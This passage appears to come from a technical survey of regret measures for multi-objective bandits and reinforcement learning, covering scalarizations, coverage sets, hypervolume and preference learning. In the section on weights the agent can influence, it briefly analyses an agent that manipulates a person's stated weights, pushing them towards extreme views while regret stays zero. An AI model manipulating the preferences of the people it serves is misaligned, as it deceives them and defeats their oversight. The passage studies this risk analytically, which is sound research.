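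The defence fairly describes what the designers wanted, but it is weaker as a claim about what the measures achieve. Choosing (0, 0) when (1, 0) and (0, 1) are available is plainly wasteful, and Pareto regret does not count this waste. The defence also doesn't support reading low regret as a sign that an agent has left its incomparable options unranked. Pareto-UCB1 does behave much like such an agent in the running example. If C improves slightly to (0.41, 0.41), the algorithm still chooses A, B and C about equally often, whereas a merely indifferent agent would switch to C. But we learn this from the algorithm itself, not from its regret bound, which would be equally true of a learner that had chosen A from the start.

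## Regret measured by weighting the objectives

Pareto regret treats A, B and C as equally acceptable, so it cannot express a trade-off that somebody wants. The usual way to express one is a scalarization, a function that turns a reward vector into a single number, most commonly by a weighted sum. Regret then depends on the weights. A designer may fix them in advance, a user may announce them before each choice, or an analyst may look afterwards for the weights under which the learner does worst. The same policy can have no regret in one of these cases and high regret in another.

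### One fixed weighting

For a list of weights w that are non-negative and sum to one, the regret over T rounds is

R_w(T) = Σ_t (max_a w·μ(a) − w·μ(a_t)),

where w·μ(a) is the weighted sum of arm a's average rewards. This is ordinary scalar regret with the weighted sum as the reward, so any standard bandit algorithm keeps it sublinear. With two objectives, one number is enough to describe the weights, and w will again stand for the weight on the first objective. At w = 0.9, A is worth 0.9 and C is worth 0.4, so each choice of C costs 0.5.

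*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that any weight vector introduces a complete ordering of the behaviours it compares. A designer who picks positive weights has therefore picked a completion of the partial order, and low regret shows that the agent follows it. At w = 0.9 only A is best, so sublinear regret means that the agent chooses A in almost every round. This rules out random choice between A and B, which Pareto regret did not.

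Equal weights only produce a tie between A and B, which is not enough to stay neutral. At w = 0.5, always choosing A and tossing a coin between A and B both have zero regret. But after any small improvement to A, sublinear regret again requires the agent to choose A almost always.

### Weighted sums and Chebyshev scalarization

No weighted sum puts C first, but this matters only if the learner must commit to one arm, because a coin toss between A and B dominates C. More generally, *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that weighted sums with positive weights find every undominated policy if policies may randomize, but can miss some if they may not.

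Chebyshev scalarization can select C. It starts from an ideal point z, which combines the best attainable value on each objective, and scores a reward vector v by its largest weighted shortfall from that point:

max_j λ_j (z_j − v_j), where lower is better.

Qiu and colleagues add a small constant to each z_j, which makes no difference here. The ideal point in the running example is (1, 1). With equal weights of 0.5, A and B score 0.5, D scores 0.4, and C comes first with the lowest score, 0.3. C stays first whenever λ_1 is between 0.375 and 0.625. But if the learner may use the coin toss, it beats C here too, because its average of (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.25 with equal weights.

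The Chebyshev function lets a designer control how often a randomizing learner chooses A or B. The best mixture chooses A with probability exactly λ_1, so a designer who wants A 70 per cent of the time can set λ_1 to 0.7. A weighted sum does not give this control, because all mixtures of A and B tie under equal weights, and any other weights select A or B alone. The Chebyshev function must be applied to the average reward vector for this to work. If each round is scored separately, a coin toss between A and B averages 0.5, which is worse than C's score.

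Chebyshev functions are harder to use in practice. They need an ideal point, which the learner does not know and has to estimate as it goes. In *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) report that fixed Chebyshev functions often make the training of robot policies unstable. Their method switches to a smoother function when the objectives pull the training in conflicting directions. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take the weights as an input, found that a smoothed Chebyshev function worked best in cases like C, where weighted sums do poorly.

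A Chebyshev function also gives every option one number, so it still ranks A and B against each other. It can even fail to be a completion of the partial order. With equal weights and an ideal point of (1, 1), the vectors (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9) both score 0.3, although the second dominates the first.

### The easiest and the hardest weights

Suppose that nobody has chosen any weights, and that we know only the average reward vector v that a policy earned. One generous approach is to judge the policy by the weights under which its regret is smallest. John von Neumann's minimax theorem gives this number a second meaning:

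min_w max_q w·(μ(q) − v) = max_q min_j (μ_j(q) − v_j),

where q ranges over all mixtures of arms. The left side is the regret per round under the easiest weights, because for any given weights the best mixture is worth no more than the best single arm. The right side is the largest amount by which some mixture beats the policy on every objective at once. The theorem allows us to swap the minimum and the maximum, and the minimum over weights is then just the smallest entry of the difference, since the easiest weights put everything there.

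A learner that always chooses C has the least regret when the objectives are weighted equally. A and B are then each worth 0.5 and C is worth 0.4, so the regret is 0.1 per round. Choosing between A and B with a fair coin also beats C by 0.1 on average on each objective. C's Pareto gap is still zero because it compares C only with single arms.

The identity also shows that the best choice of weights lowers Guan and Xu's upper bound on Pareto regret to exactly the improvement that mixtures offer. Comparing with mixtures also reveals losses that cumulative Pareto regret misses. For example, choosing A three times as often as B yields (0.75, 0.25), which is 0.15 better on each objective than alternating between A and D.

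The hardest weights put everything on the objective where the policy falls furthest short, so the regret per round is max_j (z_j − v_j). Apart from a factor of two, this is the Chebyshev function with equal weights. In the running example, the two entries of v add up to at most 1 for any mixture of A, B and C, so at least one entry is 0.5 or less and the regret is at least 0.5 per round. This bound applies even to a learner that knows all the rewards, so regret under the hardest weights is linear for every policy that does not know the weights.

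The table gives the regret per round for five policies, ignoring noise.

| Policy | w = 0.9 | Easiest weights | Hardest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Fair coin between A and B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A in half the rounds, D in the other half | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Told w first, then chooses the best arm for it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row differs from the others because every weighting has an arm with no regret, but no single arm or mixture of arms has no regret under all weightings. A learner can therefore guarantee no regret for all weights if it is given the weights before it chooses, but not otherwise.

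Low regret under the easiest or the hardest weights does not show that an agent leaves A and B unresolved. An agent that always chooses A has no regret under the easiest weights. An agent that minimizes regret under the hardest weights chooses between them with a fair coin, but it cares about the odds. With a coin that chose A 60 per cent of the time, its regret would be 0.6 per round instead of 0.5. It would give up as much as 0.1 per round on both objectives to exchange that coin for a fair one, so it fails the test of giving up nothing to shift the odds.

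An analyst who knows something about the weights can restrict their range. If w lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the lowest possible worst-case regret falls from 0.5 to 0.05 per round, which is still linear. Decision-support systems use this worst-case regret to choose outcomes while a person's weights are uncertain. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a small worst-case regret over a particular set of policies does not mean that the system has learned the weights. In the running example, once an analyst knows that w is above 0.5, always choosing A has no regret, although w could still be anything up to 1. *The Minimax Complexity of Preference-Based Decision Making in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this as an advantage, showing that a learner can select an optimal policy from pairwise questions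 without recovering the underlying reward functions.

### Weights that arrive before each episode

The theory of regret with changing weights starts with Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*. Their example is a self-driving car whose passengers differ in how much they value a smooth ride over a fast one. The setting is reinforcement learning, where each action affects which state the learner faces next. The learner goes through K episodes of H steps each, in an environment with S states, A actions and d objectives. It knows the reward functions but not how actions lead from one state to another. Before episode k it receives weights w_k, which an adversary may have chosen. Its regret is

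Σ_k (V*(w_k) − V^{π_k}(w_k)),

where V*(w_k) is the best expected total reward under those weights and V^{π_k}(w_k) is what the learner's policy for that episode earns on average.

The benchmark changes with the weights, so it is harder to match than the usual benchmark of one fixed policy. In the running example, if the weight on the first objective alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, a learner that responds to the weight earns 0.9 per round. The best fixed arm earns 0.5, a regret of 0.4 per round. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, the best single policy in hindsight also had linear regret.

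Their algorithm extends the optimistic rule for bandits. In each episode it does the following.

1. From the counts so far, estimate how likely each action is to lead from each state to each other state.
2. Give every pair of a state x and an action a a bonus proportional to √(min(d, S)·H² / N(x, a)), where N(x, a) is the number of times the learner has tried a in x. (A logarithmic factor is left out here.)
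3. Receive the weights. Working backwards from the last step, value each action at its weighted reward, plus the bonus, plus the estimated value of what follows, with a cap of H.
4. In each state, take the action with the highest value.

The bonus does not depend on the weights. It is large enough that, with high probability, these values never fall below the true optimal ones for any weights. The learner's loss in an episode is then at most about the sum of the bonuses it meets, and the bonuses shrink as the counts grow. With a more refined bonus, Wu and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order

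√(min(d, S)·H²·S·A·K),

up to logarithmic factors. Four times as many objectives at most double the bound, and once there are more objectives than states, further ones add nothing. The result also covers other scalarizations if they apply to the rewards at each step, stay bounded and do not change abruptly with the weights. A Chebyshev function of the total reward is not of this kind. Qiu and colleagues give a separate algorithm for it, which needs a number of episodes of order 1/ε² to come within ε of the best randomized policy.

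An agent that has settled on A passes all the tests based on Pareto regret but fails this one, though only if weights that favour B keep arriving. If w exceeded 0.5 throughout a run, always choosing A would give zero regret. Evidence that an agent responds to the weights must therefore come from a bound that holds for every sequence of weights, or from a run in which the weights varied.

Revealed weights come closest to the third meaning of "unresolved", in which the agent hands the choice to a person. But the person has to answer in numbers, and someone who finds A and B incomparable has no weight to report. They can't express incomparability within the protocol, since even an answer of 0.5 only produces a tie.

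### The cost of more objectives and more conflict

Wu and colleagues also gave a proof of a lower bound of the same order as their upper bound, which would make the dependence on d unavoidable. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, found a gap in the proof. The regret lower bound depends on a lower bound for exploration, whose proof uses a lemma about a family of hard problems. When the weights sum to one, all the actions in those problems are within 2ε/d of each other in value, so a learner that may err by ε does not need to explore. The lemma therefore does not hold as stated.

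Wang studies a related task. A learner may query a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state. It then has to supply a policy within ε of optimal for every weighting, without further queries. It may return a different policy for each weighting, so its output works like a coverage set. Up to logarithmic factors in the other quantities, the number of queries needed is

(S·A·H³ / ε²) · min(S, log(e·m)),

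where m is the number of objectives and H now measures how far ahead rewards still matter. Going from 10 objectives to 1,000 raises log(e·m) only from 3.3 to 7.9.

This is because a weighted reward is an average, and a small sample approximates an average well. Suppose there are 100 state-action pairs. For any weights, some average of 300 reward functions from the list, with repeats, is within 0.1 of the weighted reward at every pair. There are at most m^300 such averages, and the data needed to get all of them right at once grow with the logarithm of their number, which is proportional to log m. Wang refines this argument with successively finer approximations, so that the total amount of data keeps the right dependence on ε.

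*Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar logarithmic dependence for a finite list of rewards when the learner has no simulator and must explore by acting. The two results make it doubtful that regret with revealed weights has to grow with √d, although neither bounds that regret.

Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, argue that the amount of conflict matters more than the number of objectives. They assume that the best policy for every weighting is a mixture of K basic policies. Their conflict coefficient Γ measures how differently these basic policies behave. It is zero if they all visit the same states and take the same actions, and K − 1 if their behavior does not overlap. The regret bound grows like √((1 + Γ)·T). In the running example the basic policies are "always A"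 and "always B", so Γ is at its maximum of 1 and the conflict multiplies the bound by about 1.4.

The bound needs a second assumption, that every policy the learner uses is a mixture of the basic ones. Taken literally, this means the learner in the running example never chooses C or D, even while exploring. The result is therefore better evidence about the regret from switching between good policies than about the regret from finding them.

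Language models can take weights as part of the prompt. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train a single model on instructions such as "be 80 per cent harmless and 20 per cent helpful". Sampling mostly balanced weights in training worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but failed for humour and helpfulness. They therefore add an adversary that shifts the training weights towards those under which the model currently scores lowest. On most of their tasks, this gave the best range of trade-offs among the methods compared and used less than half the training resources of any other method.

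But a policy can earn low reward without having high regret. In the running example, a policy that chooses the best arm for every weighting earns least at w = 0.5, where no policy can earn more than 0.5. An adversary that looks for low reward would keep choosing that weighting, even though the learner cannot do better there.

### A target set in place of weights

David Blackwell's 1956 theory of approachability does not require the designer to state a weighting. A learner and an opponent choose actions repeatedly, and each pair of actions yields a vector of payoffs. The designer chooses a target set of acceptable vectors. The set is approachable if the learner can make its average payoff vector converge to the set, whatever the opponent does. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) explains that the guarantee concerns the average because the learner often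 cannot force a vector payoff into the set in any single round.

Blackwell's theorem applies to closed convex sets, which contain their boundary and every mixture of their members. As *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (2025) formulates it, such a set is approachable if and only if, for every move the opponent could make, including randomized ones, the learner has a reply whose payoff lies in the set. The learner can then approach the set without knowing the opponent's move in advance, and the distance to the set shrinks like 1/√T, which *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (2025) gives as the optimal rate.

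The running example has no opponent, so a convex target is approachable whenever some mixture of arms has an average reward inside it. One such target is an average of at least 0.45 on both objectives. No single arm meets it, but alternating between A and B does. Blackwell's method finds this alternation by setting temporary weights on the objectives. After one choice of A, the average is (1, 0), which falls short only on the second objective. The method then puts all the weight on that objective and chooses B, which brings the average to (0.5, 0.5).

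This target excludes an agent that always chooses A. In the long run, an agent that uses only A and B must choose each in 45 to 55 per cent of the rounds. None of the regret bounds based on a single weighting limits how far the agent can favour one of them. But an agent that prefers A can still meet the target by choosing it 55 per cent of the time, and the target does not require the agent to randomize or ask anybody. The designer must also decide which averages are acceptable, and a designer with no view on how to trade the two objectives may have no view on that either.

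### Weights that the agent can influence

In Blackwell's method, the temporary weights help the learner reach a target that someone else has set. *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games* (Asadollahi, Hawkins and Hale, 2026) lets a learner choose its weights strategically. The learner is judged by one fixed weighting but may use others when it updates its behaviour. An outer algorithm picks a weighting from a short list and keeps it for a block of rounds. An inner bandit algorithm learns to act well under that weighting, and the outer algorithm then scores the block by the fixed weighting.

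A player can benefit from using the "wrong" weights when other players react to its choices. In the experiment, two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers, Bach and Stravinsky. When both players used a standard algorithm, 53 per cent of the runs ended at Bach, the first player's favourite. When the first player also chose its weights, 82 per cent ended at Bach, 9 per cent at Stravinsky and 9 per cent at neither. Under one of the three weightings on the list, Bach scores higher for the first player whatever the other player does. If the first player adopts that weighting, it keeps choosing Bach, and the other player does best by choosing Bach too.

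Asadollahi and colleagues describe their regret bound as sublinear, but this is true only if the blocks get longer as T grows. The bound's larger term grows like √(hT), where h is the number of blocks. If the blocks have a fixed length, h is proportional to T and the bound is linear. Although the learner changes its weights during play, the fixed weighting still ranks all outcomes, and the learner uses the changing weights to get the ones ranked highest.

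The same possibility weakens the case for weights that a person supplies, because they keep the choice outside the agent only while the agent cannot influence them. Suppose a person would put a weight of 0.4 on the first objective. The agent should then choose B, which is worth 0.6. If the agent persuades the person to raise the weight to 0.9, it will choose A, which is worth 0.9 under the new weight but only 0.4 under the old one. Its regret is zero in both cases, because the formula uses whatever weights the person supplies. The bound of Wu and colleagues holds for every sequence of weights, including one the agent has caused.

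The manipulation therefore does not show up in the regret, and it can increase the reward. In the running example, the best arm is worth 0.5 at w = 0.5 and close to 1 when nearly all the weight is on one objective. An agent that maximizes the weighted reward it will receive, and that can affect the weights, has a reason to push people towards extreme views, even if it has no preference between A and B.

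One remedy is to record the person's weights before any contact with the agent and measure regret against those. The agent in the example would then have a regret of 0.2 per round. But people also change their minds for good reasons, sometimes because of what they learned from the agent, and an agent that followed such a change would have the same regret.

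## Regret for recovering the whole set of undominated options

A learner doesn't need weights if it returns a set of options and leaves the final choice to someone else. Its guarantee then covers whether the set is missing any undominated options and how many poor options it contains.

### Pareto and convex coverage sets

A coverage set contains a best option for every utility function in some class, so which options it needs depends on the utility functions its users may have. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) distinguishes two classes. If a user's utility may be any function that increases with every objective, the learner needs a Pareto coverage set, which attains every undominated reward vector. If users only take weighted sums of the objectives with positive weights, a convex coverage set is enough, and it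 can be smaller.

In the running example, with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.4, 0.4) and D = (0.2, 0.2), the Pareto coverage set is A, B and C. The convex coverage set is only A and B, because no weighting puts C first.

The difference matters to a user who needs at least 0.3 on both objectives. Only C meets that need, but a learner that returns the convex coverage set discards C, no matter how well it has estimated C. Tossing a coin between A and B gives (0.5, 0.5) on average, which helps only if the user cares about averages. A patient who needs both some effect on the tumour and some healthy tissue left gains nothing from a random choice between two treatments that each provide only one.

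Kubo and colleagues let policies randomize and judge them by their average rewards, so in their setting a mixture of A and B dominates C. The undominated vectors then fill the line from A to B, but maximizing a weighted sum tends to find only its two ends. With a smoothed Chebyshev function, each list of preferences corresponds to exactly one point on the line, and a small change in the preferences moves that point only a little.

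### Coverage regret and efficient arms

Davoodi and Maghsudi define regret for a learner that plays a set of arms in every round, as a website might show several adverts at once. The first part of their definition, coverage regret, is at most R if, for every undominated arm, it is possible to pick one arm from the learner's set in each round so that the total reward of the picks falls at most R short of the undominated arm's total on every objective. A learner could achieve this by always playing every arm, so the second part limits the extra arms. Each arm played has a shortfall, which is the smallest amount that, added to all its rewards, would make it at least as good as some undominated arm. The sum of these shortfalls may not exceed R times the number of undominated arms.

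An agent that always plays A has coverage regret of T, because it earns nothing on the objective where B earns 1 per round. Coverage regret therefore penalizes an agent that settles on A, which Pareto regret did not, and it needs no weights. Sublinear coverage regret requires A to be in the set in almost every round, because no other arm earns more than 0.4 on the first objective, so each round without A adds at least 0.6 to the regret. B must also be in the set in almost every round, for the same reason.

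Alternating between A and B gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than C on both objectives, so a learner can ignore C and still have no coverage regret. The user who needs 0.3 on both objectives is again left without an option, because neither A nor B alone provides that.

Davoodi and Maghsudi see this as an advantage when choices repeat and rewards add up. They call an undominated arm efficient if no mixture of the other undominated arms does at least as well on every objective. C is not efficient, and an arm at exactly (0.5, 0.5) would not be either, but C would be efficient if it were raised to (0.6, 0.6). A linear program can check whether each arm is efficient. Every efficient arm is the only best arm under some weighting, so if no two arms have the same average rewards, the efficient arms are the smallest convex coverage set. A designer who keeps only these arms assumes that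 a mixture is an acceptable substitute for a single option.

Their algorithm has two phases, exploration in step 1 and then a fixed set:

1. Play each of the n arms T′ = (T/n)^{2/3} (2 log T)^{1/3} times, and compute the average rewards and a margin r = √(2 log T / T′).
2. Remove any arm that would still be no better than some other arm on any objective if all its averages were 2r higher.
3. For each arm, list the arms it would match or beat on every objective if its own averages were 2r higher.
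4. Find the smallest group of arms whose lists together include every arm, and play that whole group in all remaining rounds.

If the group omits an undominated arm, some member of the group is worse than that arm by at most 4r on any objective. This bound is the sum of 2r from the allowance in step 3 and r from the estimation error on each of the two arms. Over the whole run, the omission contributes at most 4rT to the regret, and exploration contributes about nT′. More exploration makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Choosing T′ to balance them gives a coverage regret of at most about 4T^{2/3} (2n log T)^{1/3}. Finding the smallest group can take exponential time, but a greedy search finds one that is larger by a factor of at most about log n.

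With four arms and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 192,000, or 0.19 per round. The algorithm plays every arm, including D, about 12,000 times before it settles on a group, whereas the bound for Pareto-UCB1 limits D to about 2,860 plays in total.

With shorter runs, the group can leave out undominated options. With 5,000 rounds, the allowance 2r is about 0.48. Raising A by that much gives (1.48, 0.48), which beats C, so if the estimates are accurate, the smallest group is A and B. Davoodi and Maghsudi prove that the group becomes the full undominated set as T grows, but this can take a very long time. In their simulations with 100 million rounds, 100 arms and five objectives, there were 26.7 undominated arms on average, and the group had 15.1 arms. With two objectives, the averages were 5.6 and 2.2.

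### Hypervolume regret

Hypervolume is another measure of a set's quality. It uses a reference point that is no better than any option on any objective. Each option dominates the box between the reference point and its reward vector, and the set's hypervolume is the volume of the union of these boxes.

With (−0.5, −0.5) as the reference point in the running example, A's box measures 1.5 by 0.5, an area of 0.75, and B's has the same area. The boxes overlap in a square of area 0.25, so together they cover 1.25. C adds the square between (0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4), which has an area of 0.16, and D adds nothing, so the total is 1.41.

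The table compares five sets under both approaches. The middle columns give the two parts of Davoodi and Maghsudi's definition, per round.

| Set played every round | Coverage regret | Cost of extra arms | Missing area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| A, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.66 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Dropping C lowers the hypervolume, but including D does not. The hypervolume also depends on the reference point. If that point is (0, 0), the boxes of A and B have no area, so C alone attains the maximum of 0.16 and a learner can drop A and B without lowering the hypervolume. If the set may contain only one arm, C is the best choice when the reference point is (−0.5, −0.5), with 0.81 against 0.75 for A or B, whereas A and B are better when it is (−1, −1), with 2 each against 1.96 for C. A designer who limits the size of the set may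 therefore rank the arms unintentionally by choosing a reference point.

Zhang and Golovin (2020), in *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization*, found a way to pursue hypervolume one option at a time. In each round the learner draws a random direction λ, a list of positive numbers whose squares add up to one. It scores each option by

min_i (y_i / λ_i)^k,

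where y is the option's estimated reward vector measured from the reference point and k is the number of objectives. It tries the option with the highest score and updates its estimates, which are either optimistic or drawn at random from its beliefs.

With two objectives, the smaller of the ratios y_i/λ_i is the distance from the reference point to the edge of the option's box in direction λ. The best score in a set is therefore the squared distance to the edge of the region that the whole set dominates. Averaging these squared distances over all directions and multiplying by π/4 gives the region's area, as integration in polar coordinates does. C scores highest along the diagonal, so this method finds the arm that weighted sums miss. Google's Vizier optimizer uses the same functions, and *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (2024) explains that every undominated point scores highest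 in some direction.

Zhang and Golovin prove that cumulative hypervolume regret grows roughly like √T for standard smooth problems. This regret sums, over all rounds, the gap between the hypervolume of the full undominated set and that of all the options tried so far. The measure suits a search through a vast number of designs, where coming across good ones is the hard part. It is of little use in a small bandit problem, because a learner that tries each of the four arms once has no further hypervolume regret, even if it cannot yet tell which arms are good and chooses D from then on.

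Later work studied how many points it takes to represent the undominated set even when the learner already knows it. *Optimal Scalarizations for Sublinear Hypervolume Regret* (Zhang, 2024) states that with k objectives and T points chosen using random directions, the missing volume shrinks at a rate of T^{−1/k}, although the detailed theorem gives the slower rate T^{−1/(k+1)}. At the faster rate, cutting the missing volume to a tenth takes 100 times as many points with two objectives and 100,000 times as many with five.

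Zhang also states that no choice of points can beat T^{−1/k}, but a better rate is possible with two objectives. If we cut the frontier into T pieces with the same width plus height, each piece misses at most its width times its height, so the total missing area is of order 1/T. More objectives still require many more points, because each one can add a dimension to the frontier.

Gutowski, Chhel and colleagues (2026), in *Top-k Pareto Bandits*, judge the learner by the arms it plays in the current round, so past trials no longer count. The learner discards arms that look dominated even on cautious estimates, then greedily selects a fixed number of the rest to play, each time adding the arm with the largest optimistic estimate of the gain in hypervolume. Greedy selection guarantees at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best possible hypervolume, so they measure regret against that fraction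 of the best possible hypervolume. The regret grows at most like √T, up to logarithmic factors.

The lower benchmark makes the bound a weaker guarantee. Suppose the learner plays three arms per round and the reference point is (−0.5, −0.5). The benchmark is then 63 per cent of 1.41, or about 0.89. A, C and D together cover 1.11, so a learner can omit B in every round and still have negative regret.

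The algorithm does better than its bound. In simulations with 36 arms, three played at a time, and undominated arms along a straight line, it reached a hypervolume of 0.288, against 0.246 for the next best method. A method that drew new random weights each round and took the three arms with the highest weighted sums reached only 0.073, less than the 0.092 from choosing arms at random. This is probably because, on a straight line, weighted sums favour arms near the ends, whose boxes have almost no area when the reference point is (0, 0).

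### Identifying the set under an ordering cone

In an identification problem, the learner samples options until it can name the undominated set with confidence, and its rewards along the way do not matter. Ararat and Tekin study this for orders given by a cone of improvements. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned set contains for each undominated option one that is at most ε worse, and that every dominated option in the set has a gap of at most ε. The gap is the size of the smallest improvement, in any direction the cone allows, after which no other option is strictly better on every weighting that defines the cone.

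Their simplest method samples all options equally often and returns those whose averages no other average dominates. The number of samples per option grows like

(β² / ε²) · log(1/δ),

plus a logarithmic term for the number of options. Here β, the ordering complexity, depends only on the shape of the cone. For a cone in the plane that opens at an angle θ of up to 90 degrees, β is 1/sin θ. For wider cones β is 1. The Pareto order corresponds to 90 degrees, so a 30-degree cone takes four times as many samples and a 10-degree cone about 33 times as many. Ararat and Tekin prove that no method can avoid this factor in the worst case.

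Noise can shift an estimate in any direction, but the cone counts only some directions as improvements. When the cone is narrow, an error of a given size can change which of two options seems to dominate, even though the shortest improvement within the cone that has the same effect is up to β times as long. To be accurate to within ε, the learner must therefore estimate rewards to within about ε/β. A narrow cone makes the undominated set harder to find, and also larger, because it leaves more pairs of options unranked.

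Karagözlü, Yıldırım and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Pareto Set Under Incomplete Preferences*, save samples by dealing with easy arms early. All arms start as undecided, and their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Sample every undecided arm once, along with any accepted arm that could still help to settle an undecided one.
2. Draw a ball around each arm's average that contains its true reward vector with high probability.
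3. Discard an undecided arm if another arm dominates it wherever in the two balls the true vectors lie.
4. Accept an undecided arm if no position of the true vectors in the balls would give it a gap of ε or more.
5. Stop when no arm is undecided.

The number of samples an arm needs is roughly proportional to β²/d², where d is the arm's distance from changing status, or to β²/ε² if d is smaller than ε.

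Karagözlü and colleagues also set a stricter condition, under which the returned set must, with probability at least 1 − δ, contain every undominated arm, not just an arm close to it. Suppose there were another arm at (0.05, 0.95), close to B. With ε = 0.1, Ararat and Tekin's condition lets a learner return either one alone, so an agent that cared more about the first objective could drop B. The stricter condition requires the learner to return both.

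In experiments on 206 designs for sorting hardware with ε = 0.01, the algorithm took about 10,100 samples with a 45-degree cone, 2,600 with a 90-degree cone and 790 with a 135-degree cone. The factor β² accounts for only a doubling between 90 and 45 degrees and for no change between 90 and 135, so the distances between options must explain much of the difference. These runs used confidence balls with a sixteenth of the radius that the proof requires, so the proof does not cover them, though the returned sets were still accurate. With this smaller radius, a 90-degree cone and ε = 0.1, the algorithm needed 379 samples, whereas the guarantee's bound is about 1.1 million.

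### Sequential problems

When actions affect later states, the options are whole policies, and there are usually far too many to list. The learner that Wang studies instead returns a rule that gives a nearly optimal policy for any weighting of the objectives. Earlier upper bounds for the same kind of simulator grew in proportion to the number of objectives m, but Wang's grows only like log m and is capped by the number of states.

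The hardest problems have d final states and one reward function for each subset of those states, so m is 2^d. To do well under all of these reward functions, the learner has to estimate the probability of ending in each final state, which multiplies the work by about d. This explains both the logarithm and the cap, because d is proportional to log m and cannot exceed the number of states.

The learner samples every action in every state equally often, before anyone chooses a weighting. With high probability, the resulting rule is accurate for all weightings at once, including any that a user picks after seeing the output. A guarantee that held only for each weighting separately would not cover this user, who might pick a weighting for which the data happen to be misleading.

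Wang describes the rule as an approximate convex coverage set, so it has the same limitation as any other such set. If the four arms are treated as a single-state problem, the rule returns A or B for every weighting and never needs to return C. At equal weights A and B tie, and Wang's algorithm can break ties by a fixed order on the actions. A rule that covers every weighting may therefore contain an arbitrary ranking of the options it was meant to leave open.

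### Choosing from the set

A guarantee about a set can certify that options remain available, but it does not cover how anyone then chooses among them. *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) treats these separately, using Pareto dominance to describe efficiency without reference to preferences and a scalarization to select a single option when the system has to act on a fixed preference.

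An agent can identify every undominated option and still choose by a complete ranking. Suppose it runs the algorithm of Karagözlü and colleagues, correctly returns A, B and C, and then always takes the arm with the highest first reward, which is A. Once it has tried all three arms, it incurs no further hypervolume regret. The Bayesian learner of Elahi and colleagues, whose beliefs converge on the true Pareto set, could choose in the same way. The policy that Kubo and colleagues train takes preferences as an input and had the best average hypervolume rank on eight benchmark tasks, but if a designer fixes that input, the policy follows a single complete ranking.

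Coverage regret seems to avoid the problem because the learner plays its whole set. This works for adverts, but a patient cannot receive three radiotherapy plans at once. Davoodi and Maghsudi also analyse a version that plays one arm at a time, picked at random from the learner's set, and compare it with the average of a diverse set of undominated arms. The coverage guarantee does not require the random pick, which is a rule they added.

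The strongest reason to return a set is that a person can then choose from it. The person can do this without stating weights, can apply a requirement such as 0.3 on both objectives, and can consider things that no objective measures. The standard of Karagözlü and colleagues is especially useful here because it ensures that, except with probability δ, the agent has not removed any undominated option, whatever the agent's own preferences. This comes closer to the third meaning of "unresolved", in which the agent hands the decision to a person. The designer still has to ensure that the agent passes on the whole set and carries out the person's choice, since an agent can meet every bound on identification without doing either.

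A large undominated set is hard to choose from, and Ararat and Tekin warn that with many objectives it becomes more of a burden than a help to the person deciding. A wider cone shrinks the set. Karagözlü and colleagues give the example of three anaesthetics that are all undominated when scored on potency and ease of manufacture. A wide cone leaves only diazepam, which is slightly harder to make than one of its rivals but far more potent. Dropping that rival is reasonable if the designer accepts the trade-off, but otherwise the two drugs should have stayed incomparable.

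Identification also requires the learner to try every option, including harmful ones. Simulations can make this safe for radiotherapy plans, but an agent that learns by acting in the world may do damage before it can rule an option out. An agent that only has to keep Pareto regret low can settle on one good option much sooner.

Finally, errors near the boundary can put bad options in the returned set. If the arms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the third arm also has a gap of zero. More samples do not help, because the confidence balls always allow for (0, 0) being slightly better on the objective where it ties with another arm. The algorithm of Karagözlü and colleagues therefore almost never discards (0, 0) and eventually accepts it. A smaller ε does help exclude arms that are worse on every objective, but it requires more samples. With the 45-degree cone, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raised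 the number from about 650 to 10,100.

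## Learning which options are comparable from human judgements

The bounds so far assume that the designer has listed the objectives and that the learner sees a reward on each one. If the partial order exists only in a person's judgement, the learner has to infer it, usually by asking the person to compare options two at a time. The learner can then mistakenly treat one option as better when the person ranks neither above the other, or treat two options as incomparable when the person considers one better.

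An agent that fails to learn a ranking between two options may accept the worse one when the better one was available. Learning a ranking that doesn't exist is a more serious error if the designer deliberately left the two options unranked, as with runs of different lengths.

### Forced choices and near ties

People comparing two options usually have to name one as better. If they pick at random when they find the options incomparable, their answers split evenly. Their answers also split almost evenly when one option is only slightly better. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) therefore measures the difficulty of a comparison by how far the win rate is from 1/2.

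Suppose one option wins 51 per cent of the time. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. By this inequality, the number of comparisons that makes a learner 95 per cent sure of the win rate to within 0.005 is

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.005²) ≈ 74,000.

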